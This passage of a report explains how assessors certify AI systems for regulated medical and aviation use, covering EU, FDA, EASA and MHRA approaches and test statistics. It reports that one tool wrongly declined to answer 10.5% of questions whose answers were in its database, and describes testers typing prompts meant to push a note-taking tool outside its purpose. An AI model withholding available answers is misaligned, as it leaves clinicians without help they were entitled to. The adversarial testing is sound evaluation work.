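# Human expert judgement in certifying AI systems for regulated use

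## Who certifies AI systems and what they decide

In the European Union and the United States, a company that wants to sell hospitals an AI tool for marking spots that could be lung cancer on chest CT scans must first submit a file to an outside body. The file describes the tool, the patients it is for, the scans used to train it, the test results and the ways it could do harm. Someone at that body reads the file, sends back questions and decides whether a hospital may use the tool.

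That decision is a certification, a formal finding that a system meets the requirements for a stated use. Regulators have different names for it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears or approves a device, European bodies assess its conformity, and drug regulators qualify a tool for use in clinical trials. The assessor is the person who examines the evidence and decides, or advises on, whether the system may be used. A certificate covers only the intended purpose, which is the use the manufacturer names for the product. If the company tested the CT tool on adults, the certificate does not cover a hospital's use of it on children's scans.

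### Testing, checking and judging

People discussing AI certification often treat three different tasks as one. Suppose the company ran its tool on 1,000 scans from patients whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed, and 100 of those patients had cancer. The tool marked 92 of the 100 with cancer and 135 of the 900 without it, so it found 92% of the cancers and raised a false alarm in 15% of the healthy patients. Producing these measurements is testing, and anyone with the tool and the same scans can repeat it. Deciding whether 92% is enough is a separate task.

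Checking means comparing the file with a list of requirements, such as whether the company said who will use the tool, kept the test scans separate from the training scans, and has a procedure for complaints. Most of these questions have yes-or-no answers. A reviewer can pass a mediocre tool on every question or fail a good one because its makers kept poor records.

If a radiologist reads every scan anyway and the tool only adds its marks, the radiologist will probably catch some of the eight cancers the tool missed, and an assessor may well accept the risk. If the hospital plans to let the tool set aside "normal" scans that no doctor will look at, eight patients will go home with untreated cancer. The test results and much of the paperwork could be the same in both cases, so the decision depends on the assessor's judgement about acceptable risk.

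European device law places expert judgement within its list of requirements, which is one reason people miss it. A manufacturer must show that the remaining risks are acceptable when weighed against the benefit to patients, and the assessor cannot settle that by checking alone. The manufacturer has already judged the question, so the assessor is reviewing its conclusion, mostly on evidence the manufacturer chose and paid for.

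### Who the assessors are and what they can demand

FDA assessors are government employees. Most AI devices reach them through the 510(k) route, in which the company argues that its product is as safe and effective as one already on the US market. Novel products of low or moderate risk take a second route, and the riskiest products need full approval based on their own clinical evidence. A reviewer who finds the submission inadequate can request more information, which stops the review clock until the company answers. The FDA's drug reviewers assess AI models whose output supports a claim about a medicine, and they have a separate framework for judging how far to trust such a model.

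In the EU, certification is usually done by a private organisation called a notified body. The name comes from the approval process, in which a member state examines the organisation and then notifies the European Commission that it is fit to certify. E-HEALTH-COM (2026) reported that BVMed, the German device makers' association, counted 51 notified bodies under the medical device regulation. The manufacturer chooses the notified body and pays its fees, which creates a conflict of interest. To guard against this, the national authority audits the notified body and can withdraw its status.

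Notified bodies will gain stronger powers over AI under Annex VII of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. A body will have full access to the training and test data where its task requires it. It can demand further tests, and if the company's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate ones itself. If every other reasonable means has failed, it can make a reasoned request for the trained model, including its internal parameters. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that July, keeps these powers for medical devices and sets out codes for what each body is competent to assess. For the CT tool, a body would need one code for medical devices and another for machine learning that processes images and video. Generative AI has its own code, so a body with the right staff for image classifiers could not, on that basis alone, certify a chatbot that drafts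 radiology reports.

In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) assesses medicines itself, but approved bodies, the British counterpart of notified bodies, make the first decision on most higher-risk devices. The MHRA designates and audits those bodies, monitors devices on the market and can remove them. MHRA staff may therefore see the CT tool's file only after something has gone wrong, unless the company joined AI Airlock, a programme in which the agency and developers work out what evidence a new kind of tool needs.

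In aviation, the regulator itself makes the certification decision. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies aircraft designs, and its experts agree on a programme of analyses and tests with the manufacturer at the start. They then choose which of these to examine closely or watch in person, based on risk. For AI, they also consider how much authority passes from the human to the system.

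Independent safety assessors work in fields such as rail and defence, where a project appoints one from outside the design team to give an opinion on whether the safety argument is sound. They usually have no statutory powers, and the terms of their appointment determine what they may see. They have leverage because approvers may be unwilling to approve a project without a favourable opinion.

### Why a trained model is harder to examine

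Conventional medical software follows rules that a programmer wrote. If a bedside monitor raises an alarm when a patient's heart rate stays above 130, an assessor can find the line of code that sets this limit, ask for the clinical reason, and test the monitor at 129 and 131. The CT tool has no such line. Its developers chose a structure, typically a neural network, which is a long chain of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. They then used thousands of scans that doctors had labelled to train it, with a program repeatedly adjusting the weights to bring the outputs closer to the labels.

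The developers wrote the training program, but the training process set the network's weights, so what the network treats as a sign of cancer depends on the scans in the training set. If most of the cancer cases came from one hospital, some quirk of that hospital's scanner may have become part of the sign. Testing also reveals less about the network than about the heart-rate alarm. An assessor can learn a lot about the alarm from two well-chosen values, because a single comparison determines how it responds to everything in between, but a network that gets two similar scans right can still get a third one wrong.

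An AI system is opaque when an assessor can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow why one leads to the other. Opacity differs from secrecy. A company may withhold its model's weights as a trade secret, and a notified body with the power to demand them could end the secrecy, but the assessor would then have several million numbers and still be unable to say why the network marked a particular scan. Some models are not opaque. For example, a scoring table that adds two points for age over 65 and three for a nodule wider than eight millimetres is an interpretable model, because a person can follow the whole calculation.

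An explanation is an account of why a model produces its outputs. A local explanation concerns one output. An example is a coloured overlay on a patient's scan that shows which areas most influenced the model's output. A global explanation concerns the whole model. It might show that, across all scans, the score depends mainly on a nodule's size and edge and hardly at all on the patient's age. A radiologist treating one patient mostly wants a local explanation. The assessor has to decide about thousands of patients who have not been scanned yet, and local explanations are weak evidence for that decision unless there is reason to think the chosen cases resemble the rest. Many explanations of neural networks are also post-hoc, meaning they come from a separate method applied after training. A post-hoc explanation can sound right without matching what the network computed.

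### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its heaviest duties are for "high-risk" systems and include risk management, data quality, technical documentation, human oversight and accuracy. They were due to start in August 2026 for some systems and a year later for others. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, and in July 2026 the European Union postponed these duties.

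| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amending regulation enters into force. Notified bodies under product laws such as the device regulation may assess AI Act requirements, provided that an authority has already checked their independence and competence |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to say where product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, so that duplicate duties can shrink |
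| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and biometric identification |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for those notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act itself |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI in products under the laws listed in Annex I, including medical devices |

The CT tool belongs to the last group. AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk if it is either the product itself or a safety component, and the law governing that product requires assessment by an outside body. Tools already on the market before 2 August 2028 are exempt from the new duties until their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Assessors are therefore likely to see near-identical tools under different rules for some years.

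Annex I has two parts, and much of the current argument is about which part a law belongs in. For products under Section A, which includes medical devices, the AI Act's requirements apply directly, and the notified body checks them in the same assessment as the device rules. For Section B products, the Commission instead has to carry the requirements over into the sector's own rules. Aviation is in Section B, so EASA remains the certifier, and the Commission must take the AI Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components. The July amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. AI that a company uses only to develop a medicine is in neither Annex I nor Annex III, which leaves it mainly to the drug regulators.

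### The dispute over medical devices

The 2028 date for medical devices may change. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of the device rules in its *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025). An evaluation had found that the existing rules caused unnecessary costs, administrative bottlenecks and delays in getting devices to patients, according to Amand-Eeckhout (2026) of the European Parliament's research service. GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the umbrella body of Germany's statutory health insurers, calculates that the reform would change more than three quarters of the articles in the medical device regulation.

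Two of the changes affect AI. The first would move medical devices to Section B. *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* (Simmons & Simmons) explains that a high-risk requirement in the AI Act would then apply to a device only if a further Commission act made it applicable. The second would put some software into lower risk classes, where a notified body would no longer have to assess it (Baker McKenzie, 2025). Under the current AI Act, a device that needs no outside assessment is not high-risk by the product route. Reclassification alone would therefore remove some AI software from both notified-body assessment and this high-risk category, even if devices stayed in Section A.

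Reformers argue that subjecting a product to two overlapping laws makes it harder to certify without making it safer. According to E-HEALTH-COM (2026), the German electrical industry association ZVEI supports the move to Section B because it would put the whole procedure in one law and avoid contradictions between the two. The German chambers of commerce, in DIHK (2026), also complain of overlapping rules for software. Some assessors also see merit in closer alignment. DNV, a Norwegian notified body, told Medical Device Network that capacity was already stretched and that harmonising the two laws was a "real opportunity" to streamline assessment. Reformers also say that moving the requirements would not mean dropping them. Sebastian Fischer of the testing company TÜV SÜD expects them to end up in an annex of the device regulations, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory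 staff.

The TÜV association (TÜV-Verband), which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, disagrees. In September 2026 it warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) against a "sector exit" of medical devices from the AI Act under cover of the device reform. On 3 December, the day the European Parliament's health committee voted, it said that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn fees as notified bodies, so the association has a stake in the outcome. Its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Überarbeitung der Medizinprodukteverordnung MDR 2017/745/EU* (2024), lists independent third-party testing among its aims. The manufacturers' associations also have an interest in cheaper and faster certificates.

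Apart from the parties' interests, much of the dispute is about drafting. When lawmakers moved machinery to Section B, they required the Commission to add matching AI requirements to machinery law and have them apply by 2 August 2028, expressly to avoid a legal gap. If the device reform includes an equally firm duty and deadline, the objection to moving devices would be much weaker. The objection to lower risk classes would remain, because an outside assessor would no longer see the file, and no wording of the requirements can replace that review.

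The European Parliament's public health committee kept most of the Commission's proposal and added some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Health ministers reached their own political agreement on 8 December, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). The same day, TÜV-Verband welcomed parts of the ministers' text in *Medizinprodukte*, but proposed lighter and cheaper checks for manufacturers with a proven record of quality and safety instead of lower requirements for everyone. Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a common text. Until they do, an assessor with the CT tool's file works under the 2017 device regulation and has to plan for the AI Act's requirements to apply as well from August 2028.

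## Defining the use and setting the evidence it needs

The CT tool's 92% figure could be acceptable in one hospital workflow and dangerous in another, and a hospital can switch between the two without changing the software. An assessor can therefore approve a model only for a described use.

Regulators have two terms for the description of how an AI system will be used. The FDA's drug reviewers use "context of use", which means the specific role and scope of a model in answering a specific question, including who uses the output, on which cases and with what other evidence. Device assessors use "intended purpose". The two overlap considerably, but the intended purpose also legally determines whether a product counts as a medical device and which risk class it falls into.

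### The FDA's seven steps

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) gives the most explicit method for deciding what evidence a use requires. It is draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce data about a medicine's safety, effectiveness or quality. It doesn't cover AI that searches for new drugs or only helps with office work. The FDA issued it on 7 January 2025 and took comments until 7 April, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2025). It is unclear whether the agency has since finalised it, so the steps below come from the draft, which binds neither the FDA nor companies.

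In step 1, the company states the question the model will help answer. In the FDA's clinical example, a hypothetical Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to send some participants home instead, and the question is which ones are at low enough risk. In the manufacturing example, Drug B comes in multi-dose vials, and an AI system inspects images of every vial. The question is whether the vials contain the right volume.

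Step 2 defines the context of use. For Drug A, the model predicts each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and that prediction alone determines who goes home. For Drug B, the model checks vials for incorrect volume, but the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch before releasing the batch.

In step 3 the company rates the model risk, which combines two ratings. Model influence is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad a wrong answer would be, given the severity and probability of the harm. The company has to rate the consequence without regard to how it uses the model, because a participant who has the reaction at home is in the same danger whether the decision to send them there was based on a model or made by a doctor. Drug A scores high on both, so the model risk is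 high. For Drug B the consequence is also high, since a wrong volume can lead to medication errors, but the influence is low because of the sample measurements. The FDA rates this model risk as medium.

Model risk in this sense has little to do with the model's quality. Even an excellent model carries a high risk if it alone decides a dangerous question, and the risk may be low for a poor model that hardly affects the decision. The FDA acknowledges that the ratings are also matters of judgement and encourages companies to discuss them with its staff before running their tests.

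In step 4, the company plans how to show that the model can be trusted in this context of use. It describes the model, the data and the training, and explains how it will test the finished model on data not used in development. The FDA may ask for very little for some low-risk models, but for high-risk models it may ask for everything on its list and more, and it expects stricter performance criteria. The company carries out the plan in step 5 and reports the results in step 6, along with any departures from the plan.

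Step 7 is the decision on whether the model is adequate for the context of use. If it is not, the FDA lists five possible responses:

- add other kinds of evidence, so that the model has less influence
- test more rigorously or add development data
- introduce controls that reduce the risk
- change the modelling approach
- reject or revise the context of use

Three of the five leave the model as it is and change its surroundings.

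### What a second check changes

Suppose the company adds a physician to the Drug A trial who examines each participant's laboratory values before they go home and can keep them in hospital. The model no longer decides alone, so its influence falls. If its influence falls to low, the model risk becomes medium, by the same reasoning the FDA applied to Drug B. The risk cannot fall further, because a wrong decision would still put someone's life at risk. Conversely, if the factory making Drug B stops measuring samples, the model becomes the only check on volume and the model risk rises to high.

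| Case | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, FDA's example | High | High | High |
| Drug A with an effective independent review | Low | High | Medium |
| Drug B, FDA's example | Low | High | Medium |
| Drug B without sample measurements | High | High | High |

With a medium rating, the Drug A company could argue for less demanding performance criteria and a less detailed submission. But the FDA would also want it to test the physician and the model working together, as it does wherever a human is part of the process. Suppose 50 of 1,000 participants would have the reaction and the model classes four of them as low risk. A physician who forms an opinion from the laboratory values first might stop three of the four from leaving, but one who sees "low risk" on the screen and signs will stop none. In that second case, the model's output alone will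 still determine the decision, even though the paperwork rates its influence as low. The assessor needs to know what the physician sees first, how much time there is for each case, and how often physicians overruled the model in testing.

The check on Drug B also has a weakness, because measuring a sample shows whether a batch as a whole is off but will rarely catch a single bad vial. If the AI system misses one underfilled vial in a batch of 10,000 and the factory measures 50, the chance that the sample includes that vial is one in 200. A low rating for influence makes sense if the question is whether to release the batch, but it is harder to defend if the question is whether each vial meets its specification. An assessor who accepts the company's wording of the question in step 1 may therefore also be accepting most of the risk rating.

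### EASA's approach in aviation

EASA also asks for more evidence as more depends on the AI, but it starts by classifying systems according to how authority is divided between the AI and the human. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes four levels. At Level 0 the AI gathers and analyses information with no link to a decision. At Level 1 it assists a person who decides. At Level 2 it makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention in real time.

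The other factor is the effect of a failure. Aircraft certification already sorts failures by severity, from those with no effect on safety to catastrophic ones, and requires stronger evidence for the worse classes. If a neural network that finds the runway in camera images only draws an outline on a display during a clear-weather approach, and the pilot can see the runway through the windscreen, a wrong outline is mostly a nuisance. If the network steers the aircraft and the pilot has a few seconds to notice an error, the same mistake could cause a crash. The second use needs much stronger evidence, even if the network is identical.

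EASA also ties the evidence to an operational domain, the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work. For the runway network, this might cover daylight, certain kinds of runway and a minimum visibility. Good results inside that range are not reliable evidence of how it would perform in night landings. The AI component may need a narrower range than the aircraft. If the aircraft can land in heavy rain but the developers tested the network only in dry weather, something has to detect the rain and stop the aircraft from relying on the network.

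Getting from the first range to the second is difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about the whole system into requirements for the AI part. This matters most for learning assurance, EASA's name for the controls on how developers build and check a trained model. If developers define the range poorly, they can follow every later step correctly and still collect evidence about the wrong conditions.

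EASA treats second checks much as the FDA does, but is stricter. It suggests that an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may need no qualification of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. Without that verification, a tool that people rely on for safety-related work should be qualified to a depth that matches the risk. A check like Drug B's would not meet this standard, since the factory verifies only a sample.

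EASA has begun turning these ideas into formal rules. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The rulemaking group included the US Federal Aviation Administration and companies such as Boeing, Thales and Amazon, and the consultation ran until February 2026, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. The proposal prepares for Levels 1 and 2. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers systems unsuitable for such applications if nobody can understand or track how they work.

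NPA 2025-07 is a generic framework. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, is meant to apply it to the regulations for each area of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists the rules that the agency intends to amend, which cover airworthiness, flight operations, drones, air traffic control and aerodromes, among others. When EASA summarised its recent work for the September 2026 conference, it named the first proposal and a draft third issue of its AI guidance from June, but no second proposal. At that point, applicants had a draft of the general framework but still lacked the rules that would apply it to their own field.

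### When a product leaves its stated purpose

The FDA and EASA both assume that a developer can state what a system will do and that the system will keep to it. The second assumption is weak for products built on large language models, because these models can write about anything, regardless of the use stated on the label. By contrast, a network that marks spots on CT scans can mark them wrongly but cannot start recommending drugs.

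The MHRA examined this problem in Phase 2 of its AI Airlock, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and accepted seven products from 51 applications. Its main finding on intended purpose was that devices based on language models may start to perform functions outside their stated purpose if they lack active guardrails, which are controls that check or block the model's output (MHRA, *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, 2026). The evidence came mainly from two products and is of very different kinds.

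TORTUS is a note-taking tool that transcribes a consultation and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a clinical note or referral letter. The clinician must review the document before it enters the patient's record. According to its intended purpose, the tool produces documentation and does not replace a clinician's decisions on diagnosis or treatment. On that basis its maker, TORTUS AI, certified it as a Class I device, the lowest risk class, without an outside assessor.

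The company then measured how often the notes drifted from that purpose, and described the results in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). Software split each note into short passages and searched the transcript and anything the clinician had typed for support for each one. A second language model then classified each unsupported passage by whether it could lead to a diagnosis being made or changed, alter a prescription, or affect a clinical decision in some other way. If any passage met at least one of these criteria, the whole note counted as having drifted.

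TORTUS has two safety mechanisms. The Shell compares the finished note with its sources and removes or rewrites unsupported statements. The Context Guardrail screens the clinician's typed text for instructions outside the tool's purpose, such as a request for a treatment plan. The company ran consultations with each mechanism on and off. Some were simulated, and the company added typed prompts to these to try to make the tool drift from its purpose. The others were real, and the drift analysis covered 580 of them.

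| Mechanisms switched on | Simulated notes with drift | Real notes with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 10% | 20% |

The 39% is not the share of notes that contained an invented diagnosis. In an average note, 2.9% of the passages counted as drift without the mechanisms, and a little over 1% with both. The third question is also very broad. One flagged passage advised the patient to seek help if symptoms got worse, which is ordinary advice that nobody had given in that consultation. About 1% of the simulated notes with both mechanisms on had a flag for prescriptions, and fewer had one for diagnosis, so nearly all the drift fell under "other". The verdicts came from a language model, and the company was testing its own product.

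An invented sentence in a note is an error, and making errors does not give a device a new purpose. A change of purpose would look more like a note that lists likely diagnoses in order because clinicians find that useful. If the consultation supported every word of such a list, the test would never flag it, because only unsupported passages reached the second model. The figures are therefore good evidence that the tool, without its controls, often adds material that could affect care, but weaker evidence of how often it does a different job from the one on its label.

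The Context Guardrail had a clear effect in the simulated consultations but no statistically significant effect in the real ones, probably because real clinicians rarely try to manipulate the tool. The other mechanism, the Shell, worked in both. An assessor who saw only the simulated results would have overestimated how much the Guardrail protects in routine use. The Guardrail may still be worth having against deliberate misuse, but that claim needs separate evidence.

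The evidence on Numan, a digital healthcare company, comes only from discussion. Its conversational system, Nu, coaches people in a weight-loss programme, some of whom take obesity drugs. Numan regards Nu as a wellbeing product, not a medical device. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* describes a workshop on 5 February 2026 at which regulators, clinicians, developers and others considered when Nu would become a medical device. Numan gave them four versions of Nu. The first offered general lifestyle advice, the second used personal data such as sleep and weight, the third added blood results that a clinician had reviewed, and the fourth also remembered the user's history and tailored its answers to it.

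Participants were comfortable with general advice and saw the main shift when Nu began to explain a person's own blood results, but they could not agree on an exact boundary. Telling a user that their iron is low may be information, while telling them that they have iron-deficiency anaemia sounds like a diagnosis, yet both could lead the user to do the same thing. Participants thought that even advice to walk 10,000 steps a day, which most people would call a lifestyle tip, might be medical when the user was taking obesity medication.

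The MHRA reports that participants treated wording and disclaimers as meaningful signals when they discussed intended purpose in the abstract, but went mostly by what the product did when they looked at concrete scenarios. They did not think a line such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" could settle a product's intended purpose if the rest of the product invited people to rely on it. The MHRA also warns that a developer can add low-risk features one at a time and end up with a product that does something none of them did alone. Reviewing each new feature by itself would miss this.

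Device law classifies a product by what the manufacturer intends, as shown in its labels, instructions and advertising. This rule is reasonable, because if every failure could change a product's class, a manufacturer would not know which requirements applied until the product was in use. But the rule depends on someone comparing the intended purpose statement with the product, and for Class I devices nobody outside the company has to do this. Members of the Airlock's expert committee pointed out that the process for putting these devices on the market includes no check of the statement.

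The MHRA recommends treating intended purpose as something a manufacturer has to maintain for as long as the product is in use. It advises manufacturers to show what a product does with example outputs and accounts of how people use it, and suggests that approved bodies consider asking for these. This would help with products near the boundary, since an assessor can learn more from 50 typical conversations with Nu than from its label. But the examples would have to come from ordinary use, because a manufacturer that picks its own can leave out the ones that cause trouble.

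### Approving updates in advance

Unlike drift, product updates are deliberate, but an approval covers only the version that the assessor examined. A manufacturer normally has to return to its assessor when a change is significant, but it is hard to judge which changes to an AI product are significant. PANProfiler Colorectal, another Airlock product, analyses images of bowel cancer tissue for signs of a defect in DNA repair. Version 1.1 improved its performance without changing its purpose or risk class, and its makers found no clear criteria for whether this counted as significant. Depending on how cautious it is, a company may resubmit everything for a small improvement or release an important change without reassessment.

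In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, the tests each new version must pass and what it will do if a version fails. The assessor reviews the plan together with the product, and later changes that stay within the plan do not need a full new assessment. A plan for the CT tool might allow retraining on images from new scanner models if the new version finds at least as many cancers in a fixed set of test scans and raises no more false alarms. It would not allow the manufacturer to extend the tool to children's scans, because that would change the intended purpose.

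In the Airlock, NHS England worked out a detailed plan for changing Safe Summarisation, a tool that drafts hospital discharge summaries. The plan covers changes to the prompts, reference data, underlying language model and monitoring settings. Each kind of change has its own triggers and evidence requirements, and a person must sign it off. The team uses the same measures, including how often the tool invents content and how complete its summaries are, to monitor it in service and to test proposed changes. If a new version misses a threshold, the change does not go ahead. Setting those thresholds is a separate statistical and clinical question.

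The technical size of a change is a poor guide to whether it belongs in a plan. One possibility raised for DeepX AI, a tool for sorting suspicious skin lesions, was to use a plan to reduce, in stages, how often a clinician has to confirm its output. The model's weights could stay the same throughout, but its influence, in the FDA's terms, would rise at every stage. By the last stage, the tool would have a different context of use from the one the assessor approved. The MHRA notes that such a change may alter the device's risk profile and even its class. An assessor has good reason to ask for a new review at that point, however carefully the company has planned the stages.

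The same shift can happen without anyone deciding to make it. In real consultations with both mechanisms on, the sources supported 98.9% of the passages in an average TORTUS note, so roughly one passage in 90 lacked support. Workshop participants observed that clinicians who see such reliable output may gradually check it less. The tool's influence then grows without any change to the software, so a change control plan will not catch it. Monitoring might catch it, for instance by recording how long clinicians spend reviewing each note and how much they edit, which the MHRA regards as possible indirect signs of how closely people are still checking.

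Regulators have adopted such plans at different speeds. The FDA issued guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. For AI in drug manufacturing, the FDA's 2025 draft refers companies to an existing procedure for agreeing in advance which changes they can make without a prior submission. Under the EU's AI Act, changes that a provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Britain had no formal provisions during Phase 2, and the draft regulations that followed in 2026 apply only to products that an approved body oversees. They would not cover TORTUS, a self-certified Class I device, because a plan needs an assessor to approve it.

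## What test results show about the intended use

Once the use is defined, the main evidence about it is usually a test score, and a score describes only the cases in the test. If the CT tool found 92% of the cancers in 1,000 scans, an assessor who approves it for a hospital is predicting how it will do on scans that nobody has taken yet. That prediction rests on four assumptions:

- The test cases resemble the cases in use, including how common the condition is, how advanced it is and what equipment produced the data.
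- The reference answers, which decide whether the test counts an output as right or wrong, are sound.
- The pass mark reflects a difference that matters in practice.
- The people who use the output behave as the test assumed.

Every figure in a test report can be correct while one of these assumptions is false, so the assessor has to examine them separately.

### How common the condition is

Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90% of the patients who have a disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it clears 90% of those who don't. The company tests it on 1,000 patients, half of whom have the disease. The tool correctly flags 450 of the 500 sick patients and wrongly flags 50 of the 500 healthy ones, so 90% of its 500 positive results are right.

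Now a clinic uses the same tool on 1,000 people of whom 2% have the disease. The tool flags 18 of the 20 sick people, but it also flags 98 of the 980 healthy ones. Only 18 of its 116 positive results are right, or about 16%. The tool works exactly as well as before, but healthy people now outnumber sick people by 49 to one, and so most of the flags are false alarms. The general formula, in which prevalence is the share of people who have the disease, is:

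share of positive results that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Companies have a good reason to test on sets with many positive cases, because at a prevalence of 2% they would need about 5,000 patients to find 100 with the disease. The resulting sensitivity and specificity can still be useful, but the assessor has to recalculate the share of positive results that are correct for the clinic that will use the tool.

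Negative results, by contrast, are more reliable in the clinic. In the company's test, 50 of 500 were wrong, but in the clinic only two of 884 are. This low error rate is less impressive than it looks, because a tool that called everybody healthy would also be right 98% of the time there.

All this assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same in the clinic, and often they don't. Patients already in hospital tend to have larger tumours than people who come for screening, and larger tumours are easier to find. An assessor judging the CT tool for screening needs its results for small, early cancers, not just the 92% across all cancers.

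### What a test with no failures can show

SmartGuideline, made by the company AutoMedica, took part in the pilot phase of the MHRA's AI Airlock. It answers clinicians' questions about treatment with a language model that draws on a database of British clinical guidelines and cites them. In the pilot, it produced no hallucinations (plausible but false statements) in 436 questions, while a baseline model produced 23.

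A true rate of zero would explain the clean result, but so would a low rate and some luck. If each answer has a probability p of containing a hallucination, the chance of seeing none in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that the test leaves open at 95% confidence, one sets this chance to 5% and solves for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3 ÷ n

For 436 questions, the limit on the rate of false answers is about 0.7%. If clinicians asked the tool 10,000 questions, a rate at that limit would mean roughly 70 false answers.

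Even that limit holds only if the test questions are like a random sample of the questions clinicians will ask. Clinicians abbreviate, leave out facts, and ask about patients with three diseases at once, and a test set of tidy questions would reveal little about how the tool handles such questions. Repeating questions also weakens the result. If a developer asked a tool 109 questions four times each and got 436 clean answers, the limit for new questions would be nearer 2.7%, because the tool would have faced only 109 different ones.

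A count of hallucinations also leaves out the questions a tool wrongly declines to answer. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* gives interim results from the same pilot, after 333 tests of SmartGuideline. The tool had produced no major hallucinations, which are those that could have affected a clinical decision. But in 35 tests (10.5%) it replied that it lacked the information to answer, although the information was in its database. The baseline, the general-purpose model GPT-4o, never did this in 80 tests, but it produced six major hallucinations (7.5%). On these figures, SmartGuideline failed its users slightly more often than GPT-4o did, but wrongly declining to answer is usually less dangerous than a major hallucination.

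Workshop participants debated how much less dangerous it is for a tool to omit an answer than to give a wrong one. A clinician who sees "insufficient information" can open the guideline, but one who takes it to mean that no recommendation exists may leave a patient untreated. AutoMedica later revised the tool to reduce these omissions. An assessor comparing two such tools needs the rates of both omissions and wrong answers, because a developer can nearly always lower one by raising the other. The makers of PANProfiler, the bowel cancer product from the Airlock's second phase, proposed a "test replacement rate" that shows part of this trade-off. It is the share of cases in which the device gives a definite result and could therefore replace a further laboratory test.

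### Why testing cannot establish very rare failure rates

By the same formula, a company needs about 300 cases without a failure to support a failure rate below one in 100, about 3,000 for one in 1,000, and about 300,000 for one in 100,000. A single failure raises the number of cases needed by more than half. Testing that many cases is practical for a tool that reads archived scans, but not for systems whose failure could kill hundreds of people.

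The usual target in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. To show this by the rule above, a manufacturer would need three billion hours of operation without such a failure, which is about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies in parallel would still take more than three centuries. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), but it does not depend on how developers produced the software.

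Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion through a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what a rational observer should believe after watching a system run without failing. If the observer starts with no particular opinion about the failure rate, and the system runs for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failure is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has only an even chance of running for another 1,000. An observer can be much more confident than this only with strong evidence from outside the test.

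Evidence for a very low failure rate may come from the system's structure. Suppose the runway-finding network gives a wrong position in one landing in 1,000, and a separate monitor misses one wrong position in 1,000. If the two fail independently, an undetected error occurs once in a million landings, and each of the two rates can be checked with only a few thousand test cases. But if both rely on a camera, fog may cause both to fail at once. Butler and Finelli pointed out that testing cannot confirm independence at these levels either, because joint failures are too rare to measure. The assessor has to find grounds for independence in the design, such as a monitor that uses radio signals instead of a camera.

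A clean test record also applies to the version that was tested. When a developer retrains a network, the old test hours count only to the extent that someone can show that the new version behaves like the old one. A developer who updates a model every month can't accumulate a long test record for any version.

### AIM-NASH: a decision from start to finish

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the FDA have both accepted an AI tool called AIM-NASH for use in drug trials, and the EMA has published its reasoning in unusual detail. The tool, made by the Boston company PathAI, scores liver biopsies from patients with MASH (formerly called NASH), a disease in which fat builds up in the liver and causes inflammation and scarring. Drug trials use these scores to decide who can take part and whether the drug worked. Pathologists often disagree on the scores, and a trial may pay for a panel of three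 to settle each case.

PathAI first met FDA staff about the tool in January 2020. The EMA's committee for human medicines adopted its opinion on the tool in February 2025, the agency's first on an AI-based method. The FDA qualified the tool on 8 December 2025.

#### The accepted use

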